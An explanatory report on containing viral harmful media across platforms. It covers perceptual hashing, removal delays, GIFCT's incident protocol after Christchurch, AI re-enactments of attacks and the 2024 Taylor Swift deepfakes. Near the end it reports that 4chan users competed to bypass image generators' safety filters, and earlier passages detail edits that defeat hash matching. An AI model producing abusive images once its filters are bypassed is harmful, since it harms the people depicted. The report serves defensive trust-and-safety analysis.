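# Incident response for fast-spreading harmful AI outputs across platforms

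## How harmful AI outputs spread and what services can do to stop them

Incident response for AI-generated media means containing a harmful image, video or voice recording that spreads faster than routine moderation can handle. An incident may involve one file or a stream of similar ones. The model provider is the company that runs the AI model that made the output. Platforms are the services where people post, find or forward it, such as social networks, video sites, search engines and messaging apps. Sometimes one company is both, but more often the provider can no longer track a file once the user has saved it, and the platform cannot stop the model from making another. A few organisations also keep shared lists of digital fingerprints, so that platforms can recognise a file that one of them has already identified.

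### From the model to the audience

In a hypothetical case, two days before a local election, someone asks an image generator for a night-time photograph of the town's mayor in handcuffs, between two police officers, on the steps of the town hall. The mayor has not been arrested, but the picture looks convincing on a phone screen.

NIST's *Reducing Risks Posed by Synthetic Content* (2024), an overview by the US standards agency, divides the life of such a picture into creation, publication and consumption, with different actors at each stage. During creation, the model provider is usually the only company that can do anything. It can filter the request before the model runs, or check the finished picture before the user receives it. It can add provenance data, meaning metadata or a hidden watermark that records how the file came about. It could also store everything the model produces and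 later confirm whether a suspect file is close to one of those outputs, although NIST found little research on how well that would work. (If the user runs a freely downloadable model on a home computer, there may be no provider in a position to do any of this.)

The user then posts the picture on a social network, Platform A. Platform A may well check uploads against a list of known harmful images, but this picture is only an hour old and isn't on any list yet. *Do You See What I See?* (2022), a study of automated content analysis, explains that matching only works on content somebody has already identified. So Platform A has to wait for a user's report or a journalist's phone call, unless its own detection software flags the post.

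Most of the next few thousand viewers do not follow the poster. Some see the picture because Platform A's recommendation system shows it to them, and others hear about an arrest and find it by searching for the mayor's name. Platform A can stop recommending the picture or remove it from search results while leaving the post up. A web search engine can also drop the picture from its results, but it cannot delete the file from someone else's server.

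By now viewers have saved the picture, cropped out the username and posted it on Platforms B and C, where a takedown by Platform A has no effect. Platform A can warn the other two and add a fingerprint of the picture to a hash-sharing database, which member companies use to check uploads. StopNCII runs one for adults' intimate images, and the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT) runs one for terrorist content. A match in GIFCT's database does not trigger automatic removal, according to its *2025 Annual and Transparency Report*. It is not clear that any such database would accept a picture of a fake arrest.

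When a harmful image reaches private groups on an app with end-to-end encryption, the company's servers can't compare it with known images because only the group members' devices can read the messages. *SoK* (2023), a survey of moderation research for encrypted services, found very few examples of perceptual matching in them. *Draft amendments to Illegal content Codes of Practice for user-to-user services* (2026), from Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, similarly recommends fingerprint matching against intimate images only for content that users communicate publicly. In private groups, services are left with reports from recipients and any limits the app sets on forwarding.

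Someone who sees a harmful AI-generated picture of a mayor in a group might use the same image generator to make one of the deputy mayor. Only the model provider can stop the second picture from being generated.

### The available actions

| Action | Who can take it | Immediate effect | What it leaves in place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takedown | The platform that hosts the post or file | The item disappears from that platform | Copies on other platforms and on people's phones |
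| Account suspension | A platform or the model provider | The user can no longer post, or no longer generate | Other people's copies; the user may open a new account |
| Search blocking | A platform or search engine | Chosen search terms return no results | The posts themselves, which people still reach through feeds, links and other spellings |
| Reduced recommendation | A platform | The ranking system shows the item to fewer people | Views by followers and by anyone with the link |
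| Labelling | A platform | Viewers see a notice that the item is AI-made or misleading | The item keeps circulating, and a re-upload may lack the notice |
| Fingerprint matching | A platform, often with a shared database | Software flags or blocks copies of a known item | Heavily edited copies and newly generated versions |
| Fix at the model | The model provider | The tool stops producing more of the harmful output | Everything that users have already made |

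A weaker measure is sometimes the better first step. Truong, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Audit of takedown delays across social media reveals failure to reduce*, recommend immediate removal only for obvious cases. For doubtful ones, they suggest that a platform reduce the item's visibility while reviewers decide. The mayor picture is a doubtful case for at least the first hour, because a moderator in another country does not know whether the police arrested a mayor last night. If the arrest turns out to be real, keeping the picture out of recommendations will have done little harm, much less than deleting true news about a candidate two days before a vote.

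### How perceptual hashing works

A hash is a short string that software computes from a file. With an ordinary cryptographic hash, changing one pixel gives a completely different string. That is fine for finding exact copies and useless against people who re-save and trim. A perceptual hash is a fingerprint that stays nearly the same after small edits. The toy version in Ofcom's *Overview of Perceptual Hashing Technology* (2022) goes roughly like this:

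1. Convert the picture to greyscale and shrink it.
2. Divide it into a grid of five by five squares.
3. Average the brightness within each square.
4. Write 1 for a square brighter than the average of all 25, and 0 for a darker one.
5. Join the digits row by row.

Ofcom's sample picture yields the first string below. Suppose the mayor picture yields the same one, and add two invented strings for comparison:

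```
original picture            01000 01010 01010 01111 11011
re-saved, slightly cropped  01000 01010 01110 01111 11001
new generation              00110 01101 11010 10011 01110
```

Software compares two hashes by counting the bits that differ, a number called the Hamming distance. The cropped copy differs from the original in 2 of 25 bits, and the new generation differs in 13, about as many as two random hashes would. If the operator sets the threshold for a match at 3 or fewer differing bits, the system catches the cropped copy but lets the new generation through.

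The cropped copy matches because a thin trim shifts the picture only a little, so most squares still cover mostly what they covered before. The new generation came from the same prompt, and a person would call it the same picture. But it doesn't match, because the mayor now stands further left and the street lamp is on the other side, so light and dark fall in different squares. The hash contains no information about what the picture shows. In Ofcom's example, two very different photographs of one hamburger should not match, while two very similar photographs of different hamburgers may.

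Having to find and fingerprint each original separately is a bigger problem for AI outputs than for camera footage. An attack or an assault leaves a limited number of original recordings, and all other versions are copies of those. An image generator can produce a new original every few seconds.

### A real algorithm and its threshold

PDQ, an open algorithm that Facebook (now Meta) released in 2019, produces a 256-bit hash. It describes the shrunken picture as a mixture of broad and fine waves of light and dark, instead of comparing squares with an average. It then takes a 16 by 16 table of wave strengths and writes 1 for each value above the median. *PDQ & TMK + PDQF* (Dalins, Wilson and Boudry, 2019) counts a distance of 30 or less as a confident match. The official documentation, as reproduced on pkg.go.dev, puts the limit at 31. It also advises discarding hashes with a low quality score,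 which come from pictures with too few features to tell apart.

Two unrelated pictures should differ in about 128 of the 256 bits. McKeown and Buchanan (2022), in *Hamming Distributions of Popular Perceptual Hashing Techniques*, checked this on roughly 50 million pairs of Flickr photographs and found an average of exactly half, with a standard deviation of about 8 bits. They then edited 250,000 pictures in several ways and measured how far each edit moved the hash. Converted from fractions into bits, the PDQ averages are:

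| Edit | Average distance from the original, of 256 bits |
|---|---|
| Strong JPEG compression | 2 |
| Enlargement to 150% | 6 |
| Small thumbnail | 18 |
| Small watermark in a corner | 26 |
| Crop of 5% from every side | 83 |
| Black border | 101 |
| Mirror image | 127 |

Whether a cropped image still matches the original depends heavily on the algorithm, and PDQ handles crops badly. Dalins and colleagues found the same weakness when they tested PDQ on 225,887 images from Australian police investigations. After a change of file format, 99.96% of the images still matched, but cropping out even less than 5% of an image pushed the distance between the hashes past 30, and at around 20% the hashes looked almost random. Apple's NeuralHash, which uses a trained neural network, did far better with the crop that McKeown and Buchanan used, which changed about 6 of 96 bits on average.

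Raising PDQ's threshold to 90 would catch roughly two thirds of those 5% crops, going by the spread that McKeown and Buchanan measured, but it would also produce accidental matches. If distances between unrelated pictures follow a normal curve that far from the average, about two pairs in a million would fall within 90 bits. Because a platform compares every upload with the whole list, each innocent photograph would match about two entries on a list of a million hashes.

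Operators describe this trade-off using precision, the share of flagged items that really are copies, and recall, the share of all copies that the system flags. A looser threshold raises recall and usually lowers precision. Even a strict setting makes some mistakes at scale. The lowest false-match rate that *SoK* reports for any perceptual hash is 3 in 100 million, which would still mean about 135 false matches a day on the 4.5 billion images that WhatsApp users were sending daily in 2017.

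The right threshold depends on context, and Ofcom does not prescribe one. Its draft code asks platforms to balance precision and recall appropriately, record how they did so, and review the balance at least every six months. Ofcom's *Draft Guidance on appropriate proportion of human review for intimate image abuse* (2026) adds that a platform that favours recall should have people check a larger share of the matches. This is sensible, but human review is also the bottleneck in a fast incident.

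Researchers have tried to close the gap that newly generated images leave. *Provenance Detection for AI-Generated Images* (2025) combines a learned hash, trained to withstand many kinds of edits, with a registry of AI-generated images and a separate detector for synthetic images not in the registry. The registry depends on providers adding their outputs. The detector can help a moderator by identifying the second mayor picture as synthetic, but many harmless pictures are synthetic too, so somebody still has to decide whether this one is a problem.

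### Why hours matter

Exposure before removal is the number of views an item gathers before a platform takes it down. Suppose the mayor picture has 1,000 views at the start of the count and the total doubles every two hours. At hour 4 it has doubled twice, to 4,000. At hour 16 it has doubled eight times, to 256,000. Removal at hour 16 instead of hour 4 therefore means 64 times the exposure:

2^((16 − 4) / 2) = 2^6 = 64

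The curve is a reasonable guide to the first hours of an incident but not to day three, because real growth slows as a picture runs out of new people to reach.

By the same arithmetic, partial removal achieves little. If at hour 8 the platforms delete the posts that account for half of current viewing, and the surviving copies keep spreading at the old rate, viewing drops to its level at hour 6, a gain of two hours. Deleting the posts that account for nine tenths gains a little over six and a half hours. A platform that removes the famous original post but leaves the re-uploads may gain almost no time.

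Truong and colleagues simulated how removal delays affect the spread of illegal posts, using a network of about 10,000 accounts with connections taken from Twitter data. When posts survived for less than nine hours on average, removal reduced their spread by 95 to 100% compared with no removal. With an average survival of one day, removal reduced views and the number of people reached by only about 60%. Beyond 46 days, it had no measurable effect on how common such posts were. The model covers routine illegal content, assumes it is as appealing as other content, and leaves out recommendations from accounts that a user does not follow. Viral fakes get many such recommendations, so removal would probably have to happen sooner than nine hours to be as effective in an incident.

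Actual delays were much longer. The same study estimated how long content stayed up before removal in 2024, using the reasons that platforms must file in a public EU database when they remove something. The averages were 6 days on TikTok, 31 on Facebook, 87 on Instagram, 136 on Snapchat and 286 on YouTube, where most of the cases involved copyright. Yet most platforms report a median of under 24 hours between receiving a notice and acting on it. These figures can both be true if most of the delay comes before the platform receives a notice. A legal deadline that starts with the notice doesn't shorten that part of the delay.

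Acting quickly also makes mistakes more likely. France passed a law that gave platforms 24 hours to remove obviously illegal posts, but its Constitutional Council struck the law down, partly because the deadline left no time to wait for a judge's ruling.

### Four response times

"The platform responded within two hours" can describe very different events, so it helps to separate four moments and measure the time to each from the first public post.

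- First notice: a company that can act learns of the output, from a user, a reporter, an authority or its own software.
- First takedown: a platform removes a post or file that contains it.
- Blocking of copies: a platform starts to stop re-uploads systematically, normally by fingerprint matching, instead of removing them one report at a time.
- Fix at the model: the provider changes the tool so that it no longer produces more of the same.

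In the mayor's case, suppose Platform A gets its first report at hour 3, removes the post at hour 5, and starts matching copies at hour 19. The model provider learns of the incident from a newspaper at hour 30 and changes its filter at hour 70. Platform A can truthfully announce that it acted within two hours of the first report. But users can re-upload copies unhindered for 14 hours after the removal, and anyone can generate a new version for almost three days, by which time the polls have closed. The two companies also get first notice at different hours, so a notice date is of little use unless the company is specified.

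Outsiders can rarely fill in all four. The EU database records when a post went up and when the platform acted on it, but not when the platform first knew about it. Truong and colleagues want regulators to require that timestamp.

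## The Christchurch attack video and the shared protocol it produced

On 15 March 2019 a gunman killed 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, and streamed the attack on one of them live on Facebook. No AI model was involved in the footage, so there was no model provider to contact and no model to fix. The case matters for AI incidents because the large platforms afterwards built a standing procedure for joint response. The Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT) runs this procedure, which is still the most developed in the industry.

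### Facebook's first hour and first day

Facebook published its own figures within days in *Update on New Zealand* (Sonderby, 2019). The stream had fewer than 200 views while it was live, and nobody reported it during that time. It ended after 17 minutes, but the recording stayed up, and the first user report came 29 minutes after the stream began. New Zealand's police also contacted Facebook, which removed the video within minutes. By then it had about 4,000 views, more than 90% of them after the broadcast ended. Sonderby does not say when the police contacted Facebook, so the time to first takedown is unknown.

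The video spread around the world even though the original had only four thousand views. Before anyone alerted Facebook, a user of the message board 8chan had posted a link to a copy on a file-sharing site, so even an instant response to the first user report would have come too late to contain it.

In the next 24 hours Facebook removed about 1.5 million copies, an average of 17 per second. Its software blocked more than 1.2 million of them at upload. Facebook had to find the other 300,000 or so after they were posted, according to the Facebook post examined in Just Security's *Sizing Up Facebook's New Disclosures About the Christchurch Shooting*. The figure of 4,000 views covers only the original. Sonderby does not give a view count for the copies, which would be the most useful figure.

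A block rate of 80% is therefore an upper limit, because it leaves out copies that Facebook never found. A year later, Tech Transparency Project's *Broken Promises* identified eight versions of the video on Facebook, all apparently online since shortly after the attack.

Facebook added audio matching to find screen recordings, which were among the harder copies to catch. In tweets quoted by Good Morning America, Alex Stamos, Facebook's former security chief, called both perceptual hashes and audio fingerprints fragile and said many of the uploaders had practice beating them from posting pirated films. Each time someone found an edit that evaded matching, a company had to spot it and make a new fingerprint. Facebook shared more than 800 visually distinct videos related to the attack with other companies through GIFCT's database.

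### YouTube turns off its reviewers

YouTube never hosted the original stream, but it had to deal with copies. Neal Mohan, then its chief product officer, described the night in a Washington Post interview reprinted in The Independent's *New Zealand shooting*. Engineers hashed the video as soon as the first copy arrived. Users then uploaded tens of thousands of altered versions, at times one per second. Some added a watermark or logo or resized the picture. Others cut out snippets of two or three seconds, or turned the people in the footage into animated figures, as in a video game. YouTube's matching system could recognise videos that had been cut in half, but not the animated ones.

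Many news organisations chose not to name the gunman, so uploaders used a variety of other words in their captions, which deprived YouTube's software of one of its most useful signals for detecting copies. Mohan still agreed with the editors' decision.

YouTube normally has software flag a video and a person decide what happens to it. That night Mohan judged this process too slow and removed the human review, letting software that recognised the most violent scenes delete videos directly. It also deleted many videos that broke no rule, and their publishers had to appeal. Around the middle of Friday, still unhappy with the results, he disabled the option to search for recent uploads. This was sensible because copies the filters miss are most likely to be new, and sorting by date puts new videos at the top.

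It took about 24 hours for YouTube's officials to feel they were getting the problem under control. Mohan said basic searches sent people to authoritative news sources, but the Post reported that for many hours anyone could easily find the video by typing "New Zealand". Both accounts may be right if a panel of news stories sat above results that still included the video. YouTube refused to tell the Post how many videos it had removed. It later told The Hill that it had removed tens of thousands and terminated hundreds of accounts (*YouTube removed 'tens of thousands' of videos after New Zealand shooting*).

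### From an improvised response to a protocol

Four companies had founded GIFCT in 2017, but its database accepted only images and videos from groups on a UN sanctions list that covers al-Qaida and Islamic State. The Christchurch gunman belonged to neither group. In 2019 GIFCT widened the rules to include content from attackers who stream or record their own violence, and after 2021 it added manifestos and branded propaganda.

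It also wrote down when a joint response should begin. GIFCT's *Content Incident Protocol* set four conditions, all of which had to hold:

1. A terrorist, violent extremist or mass-violence event has taken place in the real world.
2. The perpetrator or an accomplice has streamed or recorded it on video.
3. The video depicts murder or attempted murder.
4. The video is spreading on members' platforms, or so widely elsewhere that it will inevitably get there.

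Companies, European police and governments rehearsed the protocol at Europol's headquarters in September 2019. GIFCT used it for the first time a month later, when a man streamed an attack on a synagogue in Halle, Germany. After the supermarket shooting in Buffalo, New York, in May 2022, GIFCT's *Incident Response* (2022) described an extension of the protocol to still images.

The Buffalo attack also shows the limits of what the first platform can achieve alone. Kramer (2022) recounts in *The terrorism database big platforms rely on* that the streaming service Twitch cut off the broadcast within two minutes. That is about as fast as anyone could hope for, but copies still spread on other services. GIFCT's database now holds 46,280 hashes with the Buffalo label.

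In September 2025 GIFCT replaced the old protocol and its later additions with three types of activation, none ranked above the others. GIFCT (2025) described the new process as simpler and wider in scope. The counts come from GIFCT's public log, *Incident Response Activity*, and run to 10 November 2026.

| Activation type | When GIFCT uses it | Does the attacker's footage go into the database? | Activations in 2026 |
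|---|---|---|---|
| Perpetrator Content Incident | The attacker or an accomplice made content about the attack, and it is circulating | Yes | 10 |
| Digital Footprint Incident | The attacker had a significant online presence but made no media as part of the attack | There is none to add | 7 |
| Incident Advisory | The facts are very unclear, or the event has no obvious end | Only if GIFCT changes the activation type | 11 |

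GIFCT's Operating Board, which consists of the founding companies and members elected each year, must formally decide to activate a Perpetrator Content Incident, with the executive director taking part where necessary. Governments and GIFCT's outside advisers learn of the activation but have no vote. An AI company or a victim's family cannot activate one either.

Members usually know about the attack by the time GIFCT activates the protocol. GIFCT passes on early reports of many violent events, 113 of them in 2025, and most never lead to an activation. An activation adds a common alert, a stream of open-source information about the attacker and, for perpetrator content, permission to add hashes of the footage to the database under a label for that incident. Afterwards GIFCT sends members an intelligence bulletin. It also holds a debrief with governments and civil society groups after each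 Perpetrator Content Incident.

### What happens after a match

A member that finds a clip of an attack submits the clip's hash with a label but no user data, and nobody can rebuild the clip from the hash. When another member's software finds a match, it flags the upload, normally for a human reviewer, who checks whether it is the same clip and applies that company's own rules.

GIFCT leaves the decision to its members because they do not agree on what counts as terrorist content. The same footage can also appear in a fan's tribute and in a news report, and a matching hash does not show which use it is. A travel marketplace may also want stricter rules than a video site with thousands of news channels.

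This rule applies only to the database, though, and doesn't stop a member from automating removals on its own platform. In 2019 Facebook set its systems to remove visually similar copies automatically, and YouTube took its reviewers out of the process. Platforms are most tempted to do this during an incident, when the review queue is longest and a wrong hash would do the most damage.

At the end of 2025 the database held about 2.4 million hashes for 408,000 distinct items, or roughly six hashes per item. The items comprised 329,000 images, 79,000 videos and 200 texts. Members added about 123,500 hashes during the year. Only about 13% of all hashes were labelled as linked to a particular attack. Labels for types of behaviour were far more common, and about three quarters of those were for glorifying terrorist acts.

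Among the attack labels, a few cases dominate:

| Attack | Hashes at the end of 2025 |
|---|---|
| Udaipur, India, 2022 | 119,764 |
| Christchurch, 2019 | 90,772 |
| Buffalo, 2022 | 46,280 |
| Halle, 2019 | 32,258 |
| Moscow region (Odintsovo), December 2025 | 6,652 |
| Pirkkala, Finland, 2025 | 99 |
| Louisville, Kentucky, 2023 | 3 |

The first four account for 95% of all attack-labelled hashes. The median across all 13 attack labels is 1,378 hashes, and only three labels have fewer than 100. Success with a thousand or so hashes does not yet show that a procedure would work in another Christchurch. The totals count different files that members found, not views, so a file with ten million views counts the same as one with ten.

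### Who takes part

GIFCT grew to 39 members in 2025. Seven joined that year: the AI company Anthropic, TikTok, Snap, Roblox, GitHub, SoundCloud and 4D Hype. X, one of the four founders when it was called Twitter, left. GIFCT said X wanted to focus on its internal trust and safety work.

Losing X matters more than the net gain of six suggests. Only members that have signed an information-sharing agreement can use the database, so X no longer receives hashes through it when an attack video starts to circulate. Footage of an attack tends to reach X early, and a journalist or curious user can copy it from there to any member's service. The members can recognise the copies if one of them has already hashed that version, but they can't stop people from copying more footage from X.

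Anthropic's membership is harder to assess. GIFCT counted five members that offer artificial intelligence services at the end of 2025. Its annual report also names 23 services that are connected to the database or in the process of connecting, and Anthropic, TikTok and Snap are not among them. The listed services deal mainly in what users upload, and a chatbot company has less obvious use for the database. An image or video generator could check users' pictures against it to stop them from animating a still from a massacre, but GIFCT membership doesn't mean that any company does this.

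GIFCT (2026) reported that its membership had reached 44 by November 2026, and it also reported a record number of activations. Discord and Twitch had joined the board, and GIFCT was opening another elected seat. Gaming and chat services now help govern GIFCT alongside its founders, which seems right given how much time recent attackers have spent on such services.

### How long activations take

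The log lists 28 activations in 2026 up to 10 November, twice the 14 in all of 2025. The rise is steeper for attackers' own footage: GIFCT opened its database to such footage 13 times between March 2019 and the end of 2025, and ten times between late March and late October 2026. The new framework's wider scope may explain some of the overall increase, but it is less likely to explain the increase for attackers' footage, since the older activation types already covered video and stills.

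For each Perpetrator Content Incident GIFCT publishes a short notice with the times at which it opened and closed. Three of them are below, in US Eastern time. (GIFCT writes "EST" even in summer, but the timestamps on its web pages fit daylight time.)

| Place | Attack | Activation | Close | Time open | Distinct items added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| San Diego, US | 18 May, 2:42 p.m. | 19 May, 11:18 a.m. | 21 May, 8:57 a.m. | 45 h 39 min | about 110 |
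| Montreal, Canada | 22 June, by the log's date | 23 June, 5:38 a.m. | 24 June, 4:07 p.m. | 34 h 29 min | about 6 |
| Schongau, Germany | 8 July, hour unknown | 8 July, 3:22 p.m. | 9 July, 2:28 p.m. | 23 h 6 min | about 4 |

San Diego is the only one of the three with a good starting time. The City of San Diego's *Islamic Center of San Diego Shooting Preliminary Timeline* (2026) puts the first calls about shots at the Islamic Center at 11:42 a.m. local time. Police found both suspects dead 21 minutes later. GIFCT (2026) timed the activation at 11:18 a.m. Eastern time the next day, 20 hours and 36 minutes after the first calls.

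That may have been slow, but GIFCT can activate this type only once the attackers' own content is circulating, and its notice does not include the time the footage first appeared. That time matters more for judging a response than the two timestamps GIFCT publishes. If someone posted the footage an hour after the shooting, the companies lost most of a day, but if it surfaced the next morning, the board acted quickly.

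An attacker seriously wounded at least two girls at a secondary school in Schongau, a Bavarian town of about 12,000 people, and police arrested a 16-year-old (Heidner and Blackburn, *Sixteen year old boy arrested after Bavaria school attack police say*, 2026). The activation time in GIFCT's *Incident Response* (2026) corresponds to 9:22 p.m. in Germany, so if the attack took place during school hours, GIFCT activated at least several hours later. It announced the activation publicly after eight minutes. In Montreal, the public announcement took almost four hours, though members had received their alert by then.

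Activations for small cases often seem to last about a day. The one GIFCT opened on 21 September for an attack in Rome also closed after 23 hours, but the one it opened on 18 September for Banga in the Philippines stayed open for almost 72 hours.

The dates in the public log are not always reliable for calculating delays. The log lists San Diego under 18 May, the day of the attack, although the activation came on the 19th. It lists a stabbing in Eskişehir, Turkey, under 21 August 2024, while GIFCT's page on the old protocol gives the activation date as 12 August.

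### AI-made re-creations of attacks

People were already altering attack footage in 2019, when YouTube uploaders turned victims into game characters, though doing so took some skill then. *Artificial Intelligence* (Saltman and Gilmour, 2025), a policy brief by two GIFCT staff members, describes users covering the victims in the Christchurch video with Minions, the yellow cartoon characters, both to evade detection and to make a game of the killing. It also mentions deepfakes from Indonesia in which the Bali bombers appear to urge viewers to carry out attacks.

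A GIFCT working group reviewed the existing framework in 2024 with the Center on Terrorism, Extremism, and Counterterrorism, a research centre. In its summary of the review, GIFCT (2025) reported widespread concern about a possible rise in AI-generated content around terrorist attacks and promised to use the findings in the new framework. *The Incident Response Framework*, which GIFCT released seven months later, does not mention AI in its definitions and has no activation type specific to it.

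Saltman and Gilmour describe GIFCT's approach as "agnostic of how the content was generated". This is reasonable, because a platform that removes a recruitment video has no reason to care whether a camera or a model produced it. But the activation rules depend on who made the content, so they lead to different results for material that looks much the same to a viewer.

The Minions video is an edited copy of the gunman's recording, so a member could plausibly hash it under the Christchurch label. The edit may well change the picture enough that existing hashes no longer match it, in which case each new version needs its own hash.

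A user who never met the attacker could type a description of a shooting into a video generator and get a realistic re-enactment from the gunman's point of view. On a plain reading of the rules, this video would not qualify for a Perpetrator Content Incident because the attacker did not produce it, even if it spread faster than the real footage. If the attacker made no video at all, GIFCT may have opened only a Digital Footprint Incident or an advisory, neither of which provides a label for hashing footage of the attack.

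A member can also submit the re-enactment under a behavioural label, such as glorification of terrorist acts, without any activation. The Bali deepfakes would probably fit under recruitment and instruction. However, GIFCT designed the criteria for severe content from terrorist and violent extremist actors, and a clip that a bored teenager made for attention is borderline at best. Somebody also has to find each newly generated version, establish what it is and decide whether it qualifies. A fake that only gives false information about an attack, for example by showing the wrong man as the gunman, fits the criteria even less, as does the picture of the mayor in handcuffs, which has nothing to do with terrorism.

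A later working group on AI looked mostly at other dangers. Its December 2025 report, published by GIFCT (2025), describes how extremists use AI to plan attacks, radicalise people and recruit. But it also predicts that generative models will help them mass-produce and refine propaganda, often to evade moderation, and recommends watching for surges of AI-modified content. The countermeasures it lists include prompt filters at the model provider and reporting channels for trusted outsiders. The report acknowledges that small AI firms rarely take part in joint schemes, and that safeguards on one model achieve less while others, including open-source ones, have none.

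Hashes are a poor fit for this problem. In *Investigators Community of Practice Outputs Support Member T&S Efforts*, Gilmour (2026) reports that after a year of meetings, investigators from GIFCT's members recommended sharing more signals other than hashes, with safeguards for human rights. GIFCT has since written a new confidentiality agreement to make this possible, and for 2026 it planned a group on audio analysis, shared web links and users' paths between platforms. For a generated re-enactment, the most useful signal would probably be the name of the tool and the kind of prompt that produces it, because the company behind the tool could then stop it from generating the next version.

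### Secrecy and lost evidence

Outsiders cannot inspect the database, because only GIFCT and members that have agreed to its terms have access, and the hashes mean nothing to a human reader. If a journalist's video disappears from three services on the same afternoon, the journalist cannot look up whether a shared hash was the reason or the three companies each decided separately to remove it. Critics find this troubling in a system that influences what billions of people can post, and it would be troubling even if every hash were correct.

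Outsiders can't say how many of the hashes are accurate. Members can comment on one another's hashes, but by the end of 2025 only about 2% had received any feedback. Nearly all of it was agreement, which is mildly reassuring but weak evidence about the other 98%, since members don't pick hashes for comment at random. Checking also gets harder with time, because companies delete the original files when their retention periods run out. GIFCT mentions this as one reason members may withdraw a hash, but they don't have to, and nobody can verify a hash that remains after its original is deleted.

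Human rights investigators also object that blocking files at upload can hide evidence of atrocities. Perpetrators often film their crimes, and the footage can later help identify a killer or prove where a massacre took place, but it may show the same scenes that a terrorism database is meant to catch. An investigator may never learn that a blocked file existed, and the person who tried to post it could have been a witness with the only other copy on their phone.

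GIFCT answers first that, under its rules, sharing a hash does not itself remove content, so each member can still leave up news reporting and documentation. It also points to its published criteria, the human rights commitment it requires of every member, and a review of the database's transparency and accuracy. START, a US research consortium on terrorism, wrote the recommendations from that review, and GIFCT committed to implementing them during 2025. GIFCT's incident handbook, GIFCT (2023), has a section on bystander footage. Since a Perpetrator Content Incident covers only what the attacker or an accomplice made, footage shot by victims and passers-by should stay out of the database under that label.

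The last safeguard helps in an attack like San Diego, but it does little for investigators of war crimes, who often need the perpetrators' own footage. Another label, for graphic violence connected with terrorist or extremist events, made up 16% of the behavioural labels at the end of 2025. The argument that members decide for themselves holds only if they decide well, and YouTube's mistaken deletions in 2019 show that they can decide badly under pressure. Platforms could keep blocked files in a closed archive for courts and researchers. That would answer the objection about evidence, but it conflicts with the privacy laws that make companies delete files.

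### Does an activation slow the spread?

There is little evidence either way. GIFCT's notices list the opening time, the closing time and the number of distinct items added in between. They don't include how many uploads on other platforms matched those items, how quickly the platforms acted or how many people saw the footage first. The roughly 110 new items for San Diego could mean that members were thorough, or that uploaders posted many different versions.

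The closing of an activation doesn't prove that it worked either. Under the old protocol, an activation ended when members could confirm that the amount of content had "noticeably decreased". Under the current one, GIFCT considers the time since the attack and what members report about attempts to upload new versions. Interest in almost any video fades after a day or two, so uploads would have fallen even without an activation.

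The best available figure is still Facebook's from 2019, when its software blocked four fifths of known copies at upload. This is good evidence that matching works inside one large company that has the hashes and the staff to keep making more. It does not measure how much smaller platforms gained from receiving the 800 shared videos, which is what matters for a joint scheme.

Timing gives some reason for doubt. In Truong and colleagues' simulation, removal worked best when posts survived for less than nine hours on average, but the San Diego activation came after more than twenty hours. Members can remove posts under their own rules long before the board decides, so the activation time isn't a fair measure of how long posts survived. Still, a joint step that starts on the second day can only affect the spread that remains.

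Better data would not be hard to define. Measures suggested in the 2023 handbook include the time taken to act on content, the number of items sent to human moderators and the number of false positives. With those figures for each activation, researchers could compare how long copies survived on a platform before and after it received the hashes. Since X's departure, they could also follow the same attack video on X and on the members' services, although the platforms differ in too many other ways for that comparison alone to settle the matter.

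## The Taylor Swift images of January 2024 and the blocking of searches

In late January 2024, AI-generated sexual images of Taylor Swift spread on X. Unlike the Christchurch video, these images came from an image generator, so both the platforms and a model provider could act. X's most visible measure was to block searches for Swift's name.

### The sequence of events

- By 6 January: one of the pictures that later went viral is already online. Ben Decker of Memetica, a company that tracks online threats, gave this date in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *X has paused some Taylor Swift searches as deepfake explicit images* (2024).
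- About 23 January: members of a Telegram group devoted to abusive images of women post the pictures that flood X a day later. The technology news site 404 Media found them there, as quoted in Platformer's *The Taylor Swift deepfakes are a warning*.
- Wednesday 24 January: the pictures go viral on X. A single post from a verified account draws tens of millions of views.
- Thursday 25 January: X suspends that account after about 17 hours. Other accounts keep posting the pictures. They also spread to Facebook and Instagram, according to a letter that the US senator Hickenlooper (2024) sent to X and Meta a week later.
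- Friday 26 January: X announces that its teams are removing all the images they have identified. Meta reports removals too, and Microsoft is investigating whether people misused its image generator, according to AP's *Deepfake explicit images of Taylor Swift spread on social media*.
- Saturday 27 January: people who search X for Swift's name get an error message, as CNN's *Searches for Taylor Swift on X come up empty* reported.
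- Monday 29 January: X restores the search, probably late in the day. Reporters still met the error on Monday, but AP's *X restores Taylor Swift searches after deepfake explicit images triggered temporary block* (2024) found normal results on Tuesday.

Graphika, a firm that analyses social networks, traced the pictures to the message board 4chan. Users there made a game of bypassing the filters of commercial image generators to create sexual images of famous women. Swift was not their most frequent target, according to CBS News' *Fake and graphic images of Taylor Swift started with AI challenge*.

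At least one picture had therefore been public for 18 days before it went viral. X could hardly have watched every thread on 4chan, but the makers of the products the players were attacking had good reason to watch those threads.

### How many views, and of what

Published view counts range from 22 to 47 million. The lowest is from Thalen's *Explicit AI images of Taylor Swift got 22 million views*. The others are from NBC News' *AI-generated nude images of Taylor Swift went viral on X*, The Verge as quoted by Platformer, and an AFP report in The Star, *Outrage over deepfake porn images of Taylor Swift* (2024).

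| Views | Reported by | What the figure describes | Time on X |
|---|---|---|---|
| over 22 million | Thalen | One user's post, before X suspended the account | Not given |
| over 27 million | NBC News | The images posted by one account | 19 hours |
| over 45 million | The Verge | One post, with 24,000 reposts | About 17 hours |
| 47 million | The Star | One image | About 17 hours |

Most of these figures probably describe the same post. X shows a public view counter, and reporters may have read it at different times before the post disappeared. Since the counter only goes up, the highest reading would be closest to the final total. At the post's average rate of about 2.6 million views an hour, the count would have risen from 45 to 47 million in about 45 minutes.

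NBC's figure fits less well, because it is lower but covers a longer period. The likes don't match either. A user quoted by Thalen counted 154,000 likes at 22 million views, while NBC reported more than 260,000 at 27 million. If the first 22 million views brought 154,000 likes, another five million are unlikely to have brought 106,000 more. NBC may have looked at a different post, or at several from the same account. X measures views and could settle the question, but none of these reports includes a total from the company.

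None of the figures covers the copies. Thalen found some that had been up for six hours or more and were still gaining tens of thousands of views. One post stayed up for 17 hours, and many copies were still up after it was gone, but Hickenlooper's letter gives 17 hours as the time X took to remove the content.

It is unclear for how much of the 17 hours X knew about the post. Fans reported it in large numbers, but X has not said when it received the first report. X promises in its rules to immediately and permanently suspend anyone it identifies as the original poster of such images, but this applies only once it has identified them. The company also had fewer people to do that work. In its answers to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Written Questions for Linda Yaccarino* (2024), addressed to its chief executive at the time, X put its trust and safety workforce at about 2,300, down from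 3,317 in May 2022.

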